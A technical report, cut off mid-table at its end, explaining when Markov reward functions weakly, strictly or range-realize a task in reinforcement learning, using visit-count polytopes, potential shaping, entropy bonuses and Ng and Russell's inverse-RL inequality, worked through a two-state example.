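# Strict versus weak realizability of tasks by Markov reward functions

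## Reward functions, policies and ties

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A policy is optimal under a given reward function if no other policy collects more reward on average. A designer with a task in mind looks for a reward function that makes the right policy optimal, while someone observing a policy looks for a reward function that would explain it.

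If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy collects zero reward, so every policy is optimal. The statement "some reward function makes this policy optimal" is therefore true of every policy, good or bad at a given task, and can't be used to distinguish between them.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior, and the problem that many reward functions can explain the same behavior is about as old as the field. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term degeneracy for the fact that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so an agent with that reward may act exactly as an agent with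 real preferences would. A method that always recognized a constant reward would therefore misidentify some other agent's reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still lists the all-zero reward among the explanations that fit any behavior.

An obvious repair is to require the desired policies to have higher value than all others, not merely to be optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) includes this requirement in its definition of what it means for a reward function to realize a task. Whether a reward function can meet it for a given policy depends on how the values of different policies are related, which we need some definitions to describe.

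### Environments, policies and rewards

An environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a start distribution over states, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Adding a reward function to an environment gives a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. This report defines the environment without a reward function because studying realizability means holding the environment fixed and varying the reward.

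A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. With n states and k actions, there are kⁿ deterministic policies but infinitely many stochastic ones if k ≥ 2.

Discounting gives later rewards less weight. A reward at step t, counting from t = 0, has weight γᵗ in the total, so with γ = 0.5 its weight halves with each step of delay. Discounting also keeps the total finite even though the agent never stops acting. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total, averaged over the start state, the transitions and the policy's own randomness. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

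Abel and colleagues allow a Markov reward function to depend on the current state alone, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state. It may not depend on earlier history. For instance, a bonus for entering the kitchen for the first time is not a Markov reward unless the state records whether the agent has been there before.

Once the environment is fixed, rewards on transitions can express nothing that rewards on state-action pairs cannot. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) replaces a reward on transitions with its average over the possible next states, which leaves every policy's value unchanged. Any Markov reward function then becomes a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. A reward on states alone is more restrictive because it must assign the same number to every action available in a state.

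### Visit counts

The value of a policy looks complicated, since it involves an infinite sum over random futures. It becomes much simpler if one first works out how often the policy does each thing. The visit count of a state-action pair (s, a) under a policy π is the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s:

F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

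At each step the probabilities of the state-action pairs add up to 1, so a policy's visit counts add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This total is the same for every policy, so policies differ only in how they spread it over the pairs.

Now take the value. At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of the probability of that pair times R(s, a). Weight this by γᵗ and add over all steps. Since the sums converge, one may swap their order and collect, for each pair, everything that multiplies R(s, a). What multiplies it is exactly F(s, a). Hence

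V(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all pairs,

which is the dot product of the reward with the visit counts. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write out this derivation with the counts multiplied by 1 − γ, so that they add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. The scaling changes no comparison between policies.

The formula separates the reward R from the visit counts F, which depend only on the environment and the policy. It also shows why a constant reward, including zero, makes all policies tie. If R(s, a) = c for every pair, every policy has value c times the sum of its visit counts, or c/(1 − γ).

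### Two states and two actions

A small environment from Skalse and colleagues illustrates all of this numerically. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. Each action always takes the agent to the state with the same name. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor is 0.5, so the discounted visit counts of any policy add up to 2.

There are four deterministic policies, and plain names serve them better than indices:

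| Policy | Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | Visit counts of (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "go to 0" | 0 | 0 | (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| "go to 1" | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) |
| "stay" | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| "switch" | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The first pair of coordinates belongs to state 0 and the second pair to state 1. In the row for "go to 0", the first step contributes 0.5 to (0,0) and 0.5 to (1,0), because the agent starts in each state with probability one half and takes action 0 either way. It then stays in state 0 and keeps taking action 0, so the later steps, with weights 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, add another 1 to (0,0). The row for "go to 1" is the same with 0 and 1 swapped in both the states and the actions.

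Under "stay" the agent remains in its starting state, so each state gets half of the total of 2. Under "switch" the agent changes state at every step but is still equally likely to be in either state at any given step, so (0,1) and (1,0) get 1 each.

Computing a value now takes four multiplications. Skalse and colleagues use a reward of 0 for (0,0), 3 for (0,1), 2 for (1,0) and 1 for (1,1). "Go to 0" gets 1.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1, "stay" gets 0 + 1 = 1, "go to 1" gets 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and "switch" gets 3 + 2 = 5.

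### The shape that the visit counts fill

Not every list of four numbers adding up to 2 is the visit-count vector of some policy. The agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. So for each state, the total count of actions taken in it must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow arriving from all state-action pairs. For state 0 in the example:

F(0,0) + F(0,1) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (F(0,0) + F(1,0))

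and there is a matching equation for state 1. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this the flow-conservation constraint. Together with the requirement that no count is negative, it describes the possible visit counts completely. Every policy satisfies the constraints, and every vector that satisfies them comes from a policy. To recover the policy, divide each count by the total for its state. If a state's total is zero the agent never gets there, and the policy can do anything in that state without changing its counts. (This cannot happen in the example, since the agent starts in each state half of the time.)

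Linear equations and inequalities like these define a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Convex means that the straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that this polytope contains exactly the weighted averages of the deterministic policies' visit counts.

The proof repeatedly subtracts the counts of deterministic policies from those of a stochastic policy. At each step, we choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the stochastic one also uses, and subtract the largest multiple of its counts that leaves no entry negative. The remainder, once rescaled, still satisfies the flow equations, so it belongs to a policy, and that policy randomizes over fewer actions. We repeat the step on this new policy until the policy that remains is deterministic.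 In the example, the policy that tosses a fair coin in each state has counts (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting half the counts of "stay" leaves (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which is half the counts of "switch", so the procedure ends.

So every corner of the polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy. Conversely, *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that every deterministic policy corresponds to a corner. A point that is not a corner is an average of two other points of the polytope. If a deterministic policy's counts were such an average, both of the other points would have to be zero wherever those counts are zero. The policies that produce these points would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state it visits, so they would have the same counts, which contradicts the assumption that the points are different.

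Value is linear in the visit counts, so it reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner, and possibly at other points too. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves that any policy that depends on the past has the same visit counts as some policy that depends only on the current state, so allowing memory adds no new points to the polytope and cannot raise the maximum value.

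Averaging two visit-count vectors corresponds to tossing a coin once, at the start, and following the chosen policy forever. This is not in general the same as averaging the action probabilities, which corresponds to tossing a new coin at every step. For the policies "go to 0" and "go to 1", tossing once gives counts of (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75), while tossing at every step gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The agent that tosses only once changes state much less often.

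### Four corners in one plane

The visit counts of all policies lie in a flat space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With two states and two actions, this dimension is 2, so the example's polytope is a flat quadrilateral rather than a tetrahedron, even though its four corners are points in a four-dimensional space.

One can draw it by plotting F(0,1) horizontally and F(1,0) vertically, since the two flow equations then determine the other two counts. The result is a kite with "stay" at (0, 0), "go to 1" at (0.5, 0), "switch" at (1, 1) and "go to 0" at (0, 0.5). Along each side, one of the four visit counts is zero, so the agent never takes a particular action in a particular state. "Go to 0" and "go to 1" are opposite corners, and so are "stay" and "switch".

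The two diagonals of the kite cross, and the crossing point is one that has come up already:

½ · (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) + ½ · (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) = (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75)

¾ · (1, 0, 0, 1) + ¼ · (0, 1, 1, 0) = (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75)

Half "go to 0" plus half "go to 1" is the same thing, as far as visit counts go, as three quarters "stay" plus one quarter "switch". Because value is a dot product, the same equation must hold between the values, for any reward function whatsoever. Multiplying through by 4 gives

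2 · V("go to 0") + 2 · V("go to 1") = 3 · V("stay") + V("switch").

The earlier reward function, with values 1, 3, 1 and 5, satisfies this equation, since 2 + 6 = 3 + 5. Fixing the values of three of these policies determines the value of the fourth.

### Ties

Two policies tie under a reward function when they have the same value. Under the reward above, "go to 0" and "stay" tie at 1. This is the lowest value, so the tie does not keep "switch" from having the highest. Flipping the sign of every reward changes the values to −1 for "go to 0" and "stay", −3 for "go to 1" and −5 for "switch". "Stay" is then optimal but not uniquely so, because "go to 0" is also optimal, as is every stochastic policy on the side of the kite between them. These policies take action 0 in state 0 and randomize in state 1 with any probabilities.

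The constant reward is the extreme case, in which all policies tie. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function trivial on a set of policies if it gives all of them the same value. A trivial reward need not be constant. For example, the reward that gives −1 for (0,0), −3 for (0,1), 3 for (1,0) and 1 for (1,1) seems to punish leaving state 0 and reward leaving state 1. But "go to 0" gets −1.5 + 1.5, "go to 1" gets −1.5 + 1.5, "stay" gets −1 + 1 and "switch" gets −3 + 3. All four values are zero, so every stochastic policy also has value zero.

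This reward comes from potential shaping, a standard way of changing rewards without changing what is optimal. Each state has a number called its potential, here 2 for state 0 and −2 for state 1. The reward for each step is γ times the next state's potential, minus the current state's potential. In the discounted sum of these rewards, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the start state's potential remains, with a minus sign, and the agent's choices cannot affect it. This remaining term averages to zero because the start distribution is even.

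In the example, a reward function has four adjustable numbers. Adding a constant or a multiple of this shaping reward never changes how any two policies compare. That leaves two directions of adjustment that do, matching the two dimensions of the flat kite. Ruling out only constant rewards would not solve the puzzle, because a trivial reward can have four different entries.

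## Weak, strict and range realizability

Because trivial rewards come in many forms, it is simpler to exclude them by placing a requirement on the values of the policies than by listing forbidden reward functions.

### One policy

A reward function weakly realizes a policy π* if, under that reward, V(π*) ≥ V(π) for every policy π. It strictly realizes π* if V(π*) > V(π) for every deterministic policy π other than π*. A policy is weakly or strictly realizable in an environment if at least one Markov reward function realizes it in that sense.

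The strict definition compares π* only with other deterministic policies, but it is just as hard to satisfy as one that also includes stochastic policies. A stochastic policy's value is a weighted average of deterministic policies' values, so if π* has a higher value than every other deterministic policy, any average that gives weight to one of those others is less than V(π*).

The reward function from Skalse and colleagues gives "switch" a value of 5, "go to 1" a value of 3, and "go to 0" and "stay" a value of 1 each, so it strictly realizes "switch". With the signs flipped, "go to 0" and "stay" tie for the highest value, so the reward function weakly realizes both and strictly realizes neither.

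Ng and Russell already considered the strict requirement in 2000, for rewards that depend only on the state and can't exceed a fixed size. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their paper, Vaidyanath explains that they saw they could exclude the zero reward by requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one. They had described the solutions with a set of inequalities, and *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these are strict if and only if the observed policy is the only optimal one.

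Reward functions arbitrarily close to zero still meet the demand. If we divide the rewards in the example by a thousand, "switch" still wins, but by 0.002 instead of 2. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that "maximally differentiates the observed policy" from the others (*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*). Their method maximizes the gap between the observed action and the next-best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty for large rewards. If the penalty's weight is above a critical value, the method returns the zero reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) also selects a reward by maximizing the gap.

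A milder fix would accept any nonzero reward that makes the policy optimal. This condition is weaker than strictness even when the reward is not constant, as the tie between "go to 0" and "stay" shows. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes cases where a nonzero reward makes a policy optimal but no reward makes it strictly optimal.

### A designer with a task

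Ng and Russell started with a policy and looked for a reward function that would explain it. Abel and colleagues instead start with a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. Alice chooses a task, then writes a reward function to convey it to Bob, who maximizes reward.

The two steps keep the task separate from the reward. Reinforcement learning often relies on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. If we defined a task as a reward function, the hypothesis would be true by definition. Because Alice first describes the task in some other way, we can check whether any reward function matches her description.

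Abel and colleagues consider three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (finite sequences of states and actions). They want to express more than a single best policy because a designer often has preferences among the others. Their example is a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behavior but does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square.

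An acceptable set, the simplest of the three descriptions, is any non-empty set of deterministic policies. It may have several members because a task can often be done in several ways. Abel and colleagues suggest that the task of going all the way around a grid in either direction has two acceptable policies, one clockwise and one counterclockwise.

For simplicity, the framework assumes that Alice knows the environment, including the discount factor, and cannot change it. Realizability depends only on the values of the finished policies, so a reward function may realize a task and still be hard for Bob to learn from.

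### Three readings for a set

Let G be an acceptable set. The definitions for one policy extend to it as follows.

A reward function weakly realizes G if every policy in G is optimal.

A Markov reward function strictly realizes G if every policy in G is optimal and every other deterministic policy is worse. That is, V(g) = V(g′) > V(b) for all g and g′ in G and every deterministic b outside G.

A reward function range-realizes G if V(g) > V(b) for every g in G and every deterministic b outside G. The policies in G may differ in value.

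Abel and colleagues define strict realization, which they call "equal" realization, and range realization. Strict realization implies both weak and range realization. For a set with one policy, strict and range realization are equivalent, because a policy that beats all the others is optimal.

The restriction to deterministic policies matters when the set of acceptable policies has more than one member. If "go to 0" and "stay" are both optimal, so is every stochastic policy that mixes them. A reward function can therefore at most make the two better than all other deterministic policies.

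Range realization neither implies weak realization nor follows from it. Under the reward with values 5, 3, 1 and 1, "switch" and "go to 1" both beat the other two policies. The reward therefore range-realizes the pair but doesn't weakly realize it, because "go to 1" is not optimal. A constant reward weakly realizes the same pair without range-realizing it.

Some sets of policies can be range-realized but not strictly realized. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except "go to 1", which always takes action 1. If the reward is 1 for action 0 in either state and 0 for action 1, then "go to 0" has value 2, "stay" and "switch" have value 1, and "go to 1" has value 0, so the reward range-realizes her set. No reward strictly realizes it, because the three accepted policies would have to tie, and the equation linking the four values would then force "go to 1" to tie with them. Abel and colleagues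 use a set of this form to prove that the two notions differ.

In words, they describe the acceptable policies under range realization as near-optimal, meaning that each has a value within some ε of the highest and all other policies are worse. But ε can be arbitrarily large, and a finite set of policies always has a largest shortfall from the highest value, so the condition on ε excludes nothing. In their own proof, ε is half of the largest possible value, and in Alice's case above, "stay" and "switch" likewise earn half of what "go to 0" earns.

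### Which one to use

Abel and colleagues take strict realization as the canonical notion because it fits neatly into their next kind of task, an ordering of policies, as an ordering with two levels. This reason isn't decisive, because they allow partial orderings, which may leave some policies uncompared. An ordering that puts every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, without comparing the acceptable ones with each other, expresses range realization just as well.

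A better reason is that a reward function strictly realizes exactly one set, the set of its optimal deterministic policies, so someone who knows the reward and the environment can recover the task. Under range realization, the same reward can realize several sets. The reward with values 5, 3, 1 and 1 range-realizes the set containing only "switch", the set containing "switch" and "go to 1", and the set of all four policies. To know which of these Alice meant, one also needs the cutoff value for acceptable policies.

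In one version of the problem studied in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023), Alice specifies a reward function and a pass mark c so that acceptable policies have value at least c and unacceptable ones have less. Miura notes that this version differs from the one in which acceptable policies must be optimal in essentially the same way that range realization differs from strict realization.

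Range realizability suits Alice better than requiring exact ties if she wants to screen out bad policies and doesn't mind whether the good ones earn the same reward. But an agent that fully maximizes reward will follow only the highest-valued policies in her acceptable set, so a range-realizing reward can misrepresent her preferences if she is indifferent between the acceptable policies.

According to Abel and colleagues, Bob has solved the task once he has found one of the good policies. If Bob always reaches an optimum, a much weaker requirement would therefore be enough, namely that the reward strictly realizes one chosen acceptable policy. The stronger definitions matter when Bob may stop short of the optimum, because his final policy may then depend on how the reward ranks a mediocre acceptable policy against an unacceptable one. They also matter if the reward is supposed to describe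 the task rather than only to produce one acceptable policy.

### Good, bad and unlisted policies

All of these definitions divide the deterministic policies into two groups, so Alice must classify every one. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million. Miura only requires Alice to list some good policies and some bad ones, either of which may include stochastic policies. The reward function must make every listed good policy optimal and no listed bad policy optimal. Policies on neither list may be optimal or not.

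Suppose Alice lists "go to 0" as good and "go to 1" and "switch" as bad, and has no view about "stay". A reward function that gives −1 for taking action 1 in state 0, and 0 otherwise, meets her demands. "Go to 0" and "stay" get 0, "go to 1" gets −0.5 and "switch" gets −1. This reward function doesn't strictly realize "go to 0", because "stay" ties with it.

Weak and strict realization are the two extremes of this definition. The requirement is strict realization if the bad list contains every deterministic policy that is not on the good list. It is weak realization if the bad list is empty, in which case any constant reward satisfies it. How much we can learn about a task from its reward function therefore depends on how much Alice has ruled out.

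### Fifteen sets

Four deterministic policies form 15 non-empty sets. The table shows how many of them some reward function can realize in the running example.

| Policies in the set | Number of sets | Weakly realizable | Range-realizable | Strictly realizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 13 | 9 |

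The weak column equals the number of sets, as it would in any environment, because a single constant reward weakly realizes every set. Strict and range realization both exclude the pair "go to 0" and "go to 1" and the pair "stay" and "switch", which are opposite corners of the kite. Strict realization also excludes all four sets of three policies. The set of all four policies is realizable under all three notions, but only because it leaves out no policy.

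In this environment, the strict and range definitions give the same result if Alice accepts only one policy, but different results if she accepts three of the four. Abel and colleagues also found this gap in other small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. They drew 200 random acceptable sets for each setting they tried, and found many that a reward function could range-realize but not strictly realize.

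### Better from where?

"Better" has so far meant a higher value averaged over the start distribution. Abel and colleagues use the value from a single start state, which is equivalent because one can add an extra start state from which every action leads to the desired distribution. The alternative is to require the acceptable policies to be better from every state. They mention this option but don't adopt it, for simplicity, and add that many tasks that cannot be realized under their definition cannot be realized under this one either.

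Taken literally, the alternative is very demanding. In the running example, an agent that starts in state 0 stays there under both "go to 0" and "stay". It never sees state 1, so the two policies have the same value from state 0 under every reward function, and neither can be better than the other from every state. The same is true of "go to 1" and "stay" in state 1. Of the four policies, only "switch" can be better than all the others from both states, for instance with a reward of 1 for each change of state.

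A more reasonable version would require the desired policy to be at least as good as each rival from every state and better from at least one. For strict realization, this is equivalent to comparing averages over the start distribution whenever every state has some chance of being the start, as in the running example. This follows from the standard result that some policy in a Markov decision process is optimal from all states at once, so a policy with the best average can't do worse than a rival from any state.

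### Policies with a twin

The two approaches diverge when the agent can't start in some state. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in which the agent never reaches the second state. Alice wants the policy that takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. Another policy takes action 2 in both states. The two policies differ only in the second state, so they have the same visit counts and the same value under every reward function, and so no reward function strictly realizes the policy Alice wants.

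Each of the four policies in that environment behaves identically to one other, so none is strictly realizable on its own. Only 3 of the 15 nonempty sets of policies are strictly realizable: the two pairs of identically behaving policies and the set of all four. This limit comes from the environment rather than the reward functions, because the environment allows only two distinct behaviors and a reward function can favor either one.

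A state can cause this even if some policies reach it. If the agent in the running example always started in state 0, "go to 0" and "stay" would become twins, both with visit counts of (2, 0, 0, 0), while "go to 1" and "switch" would still visit state 1.

One way to deal with twins is to treat policies with the same visit counts as the same policy. Miura's consistency condition is similar and excludes any task in which a good policy and a bad one have the same visit counts. Alice can also leave the twin off both lists. Abel and colleagues point to an axiom by Silviu Pitis, from work connecting reinforcement learning with decision theory, that rules out preferences between twins.

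Merging twins is sensible if the agent will never enter the state where they differ. If Alice cares what the agent would do there, perhaps because a fault might put it there, her environment leaves out something she considers possible. She can give that state a small probability in the start distribution. The twins then have different visit counts, so a reward function can separate them. In the running example, the agent starts in each state half of the time, so no two deterministic policies are twins, and the counts of 15, 13 and 9 are the same whether or not twins are merged.

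## Which single policies can be made uniquely optimal

If the reward can depend on the action, every deterministic policy without a twin is strictly realizable in any environment, including all four in the running example. If the reward can depend only on the state, many deterministic policies are not strictly realizable, including two of the four in the example. No Markov reward function strictly realizes a stochastic policy.

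### Paying for the right action

The simplest way to make a deterministic policy π* optimal is to pay the agent for doing what π* would do. The indicator reward for π* is

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π*(s), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π* receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its discounted return is 1/(1 − γ). No step gives a reward greater than 1, so no policy has a higher value, and π* is optimal.

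To show that π* is the only optimal policy, suppose that it has some chance of reaching every state, and let π be a deterministic policy that differs from it in at least one state. The two policies take the same actions until they first reach a state where they differ, so π is as likely as π* to reach such a state. There, π takes an action that π* would not take and earns 0 for that step, so its value is less than 1/(1 − γ).

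The condition that π* reaches every state is also necessary. If π* never reaches some state, changing its action there gives a different policy with the same value, so π* can't be uniquely optimal. So when rewards may depend on the action, a deterministic policy is strictly realizable exactly when it reaches every state. If we treat policies that differ only at unreached states as the same policy, every deterministic policy is strictly realizable.

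The proof also shows that every other policy falls short of the target policy by the total visit count of its wrong actions. In the running example, the indicator reward for "stay" is 1 for action 0 in state 0 and for action 1 in state 1. "Stay" gets 2. "Go to 0" takes a wrong action only in state 1, where its visit count is 0.5, so it gets 1.5, and by symmetry so does "go to 1". "Switch" always takes the wrong action and gets 0.

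Skalse and colleagues use the same construction with a reward of 0 for the right actions and −1 for all others, which only subtracts a constant. They offer it as a Markov version of an earlier result by Leike and colleagues, in which both rewards and policies may depend on history. Assuming that all states are reachable, they conclude that the deterministic policy π* is the only optimal one under this reward. If "reachable" means only that each state can be reached by some policy, this assumption does not guarantee uniqueness when we compare values from the start distribution. π* may never visit some state, and a policy that differs from π* only in that state is then also optimal.

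The indicator reward is just the policy written as a table of ones and zeros, which will matter when we ask what we can infer from it about a system's goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, call the problem "rather trivial" when a task is a single desired policy, and mostly study orderings of policies instead.

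### Why stochastic policies always tie

Suppose a policy π is optimal and, in some state s that it reaches, takes each of two actions a and b with positive probability. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and following π from then on. The value of π from s is the average of these Q-values, weighted by π's action probabilities in s.

Suppose an optimal policy π takes both action a and action b with positive probability in state s. If Q(s, a) were higher than Q(s, b), the agent could do better by taking a whenever π would have taken b, and π would not be optimal. So the two Q-values must be equal, as must the Q-value of any other action π uses in s. An agent that always takes a in s, and otherwise follows π, therefore does just as well. This is a different policy with the same value, so π is not uniquely optimal.

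Skalse and Abate give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where no Markov reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the unique optimal policy. With one state and three actions, the value of this mixed policy is the average of the values of the three pure policies, so at least one pure policy does at least as well.

Mixing evenly is the right way to play rock-paper-scissors against a person, because a human opponent can notice a pattern and exploit it. In an environment with fixed transition probabilities, no opponent reacts to the player's policy. If the opponent throws rock slightly too often, always playing paper is best, and if the opponent mixes evenly, every policy does equally well.

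A stochastic policy can still be weakly realizable, but other policies must tie with it. In each state, Skalse and colleagues set the reward to 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes and to −1 for the rest. The policy is then optimal, along with every policy that uses only those actions. No reward function can make it optimal with fewer ties, which follows from repeating the replacement above in every state where the policy randomizes.

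If the policy uses every action in every state, this reward is 0 everywhere. Such a policy is optimal only under a trivial reward, because every other policy uses a subset of its actions and is therefore also optimal. In the running example, the policy that tosses a fair coin in each state is one such policy. Its visit counts lie in the interior of the kite, where a linear function can reach its maximum only if it is constant.

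### Adding an entropy bonus

Many reinforcement learning algorithms don't maximize expected reward alone. They add a bonus for randomness, partly so that the agent keeps exploring. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, which is 0 when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. If the bonus has weight α > 0, the agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of

R(s, a) − α log π(a|s),

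where π(a|s) is the probability that its policy gives to action a in state s. Averaged over the actions, the second term is α times the entropy of the policy's choice in s.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), characterize the reward functions that make a given policy optimal under this objective. Their result reverses the verdict on stochastic policies. Let π* be any policy that gives every action positive probability in every state. Then the reward

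R(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

makes π* the unique optimum.

This simple case has a short proof. An agent that follows policy π under this reward gets α · (log π*(a|s) − log π(a|s)) at each step, bonus included. The average of this quantity over the actions of π in state s is −α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in s. The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. So π* has value 0, and any policy that differs from it in a state the agent reaches has a negative value.

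In the running example, one policy chooses action 0 with probability 0.9 in both states. With α = 1, the reward is log 0.9, or about −0.11, for action 0 and log 0.1, or about −2.30, for action 1.

| Policy | Value with the bonus | Value without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 with probability 0.9 | 0 | −0.65 |
| "Go to 0" | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Fair coin in each state | −1.02 | −2.41 |

With the bonus, the 90% policy wins. Without it, the same reward function strictly realizes "go to 0".

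An entropy bonus also reverses the result for deterministic policies. Cao and colleagues show that the optimal policy under an entropy bonus chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where the Q-values include the future bonuses. This probability is never zero, so no deterministic policy is optimal under any reward function. A policy that plays rock or paper with equal probability, but never scissors, can't be made uniquely optimal with or without the bonus. Without the bonus it ties with "always rock", and with the bonus the optimal policy sometimes plays scissors.

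The formula also gives exactly one optimal policy for each reward function, so weak and strict realization no longer differ. Even a constant reward makes only one policy optimal, the one that gives all actions equal probability, which solves the rock-paper-scissors problem.

This does not contradict the earlier proof, because the bonus is not a Markov reward. It depends on the probability with which the agent chose the action, as well as on the state and action. The value is therefore no longer linear in the visit counts, and its maximum can lie in the interior of the polytope. The effect also depends on α. The reward α log π*(a|s) shrinks with α, and at α = 0 it is zero everywhere, so all policies tie.

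A unique optimal policy does not imply a unique reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that one can choose any number v(s) for each state, and that

R(s, a) = α log π*(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state)

still makes π* the unique optimum. The added terms are potential shaping with the potential −v, so they change no comparison between policies. Every reward function that makes π* optimal has this form, and v(s) is the optimal value from state s. In the running example, knowing the policy therefore leaves two of the reward's four numbers free. If we see the policies of two agents who have the same reward function but different discount factors, or sufficiently different transition probabilities, we can usually determine the reward up to a constant.

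### Rewards that depend only on the state

From here on there is no entropy bonus, and the reward depends only on the state. Ng and Russell also assumed state-only rewards, which are natural when a task is about where the agent ends up, such as reaching a goal square.

Suppose that in the running example each step in state 0 gives a reward of r₀ and each step in state 1 gives a reward of r₁. A policy's value then depends only on its total visits to each state, which we get by adding the visit counts of the two actions in that state.

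| Policy | Visits to state 0 | Visits to state 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "go to 0" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5r₀ + 0.5r₁ |
| "go to 1" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5r₀ + 1.5r₁ |
| "stay" | 1 | 1 | r₀ + r₁ |
| "switch" | 1 | 1 | r₀ + r₁ |

"Stay" and "switch" both have value r₀ + r₁, so neither can be uniquely optimal. This value is also the average of the values of "go to 0" and "go to 1", so one of those two policies does better whenever the rewards differ. "Go to 0" is uniquely optimal when r₀ > r₁, and "go to 1" is uniquely optimal when r₁ > r₀. If r₀ = r₁, all four policies tie, and this is the only case in which "stay" and "switch" are optimal.

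The kite has four corners, and a reward on state-action pairs can make any one of them uniquely optimal. A state-only reward compares policies only by how much time they spend in state 0, which projects the kite onto a line segment. "Go to 0" and "go to 1" are at the ends of the segment, at 1.5 and 0.5, while "stay" and "switch" are both in the middle. A linear function on a segment can have a unique maximum only at an end, so no state-only reward can make "stay" or "switch" uniquely optimal.

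The designer has some choice over what counts as a state. If the state also recorded the agent's previous location, a state-only reward function could reward every change of location, and alternating would be optimal. The limit therefore applies to state-only rewards under a particular description of the environment.

### Ng and Russell's inequality

For larger environments we need a general test. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterizing all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the result for a finite set of states and state-only rewards. Relabel the actions so that the policy takes the action a₁ in every state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let Pₐ be the matrix whose row for state s contains the probabilities of the next states after action a. The policy is optimal if and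 only if, for every other action a,

(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry,

where I is the identity matrix.

The formula is easier to read from right to left. If V is the list of the policy's values from each state, then V = R + γPₐ₁V, because a state's value is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Solving for V gives (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R. Multiplying this by Pₐ₁ − Pₐ gives the expected value of the next state after a₁ minus its expected value after a. The current state's reward cancels because the agent gets it whichever action it takes. The inequality therefore means that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to a better state, and by a standard result such a policy is optimal.

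The strict form replaces ≥ with >. Every deviation from the policy then makes the agent worse off, so the policy is the only one optimal from every state. This is equivalent to strict realization when every state has a nonzero probability of being the start state, as in the running example.

For "stay", a₁ is the action that keeps the agent where it is, and the only alternative is to move to the other state. The matrix Pₐ₁ is then the identity, and with γ = 0.5, (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹ is twice the identity, so V is (2r₀, 2r₁). Moving from state 0 leads to state 1, so the entry for state 0 is 2r₀ − 2r₁. The entry for state 1 is 2r₁ − 2r₀. The same calculation for all four policies gives:

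| Policy | Entry for state 0 | Entry for state 1 | Both entries positive when |
|---|---|---|---|
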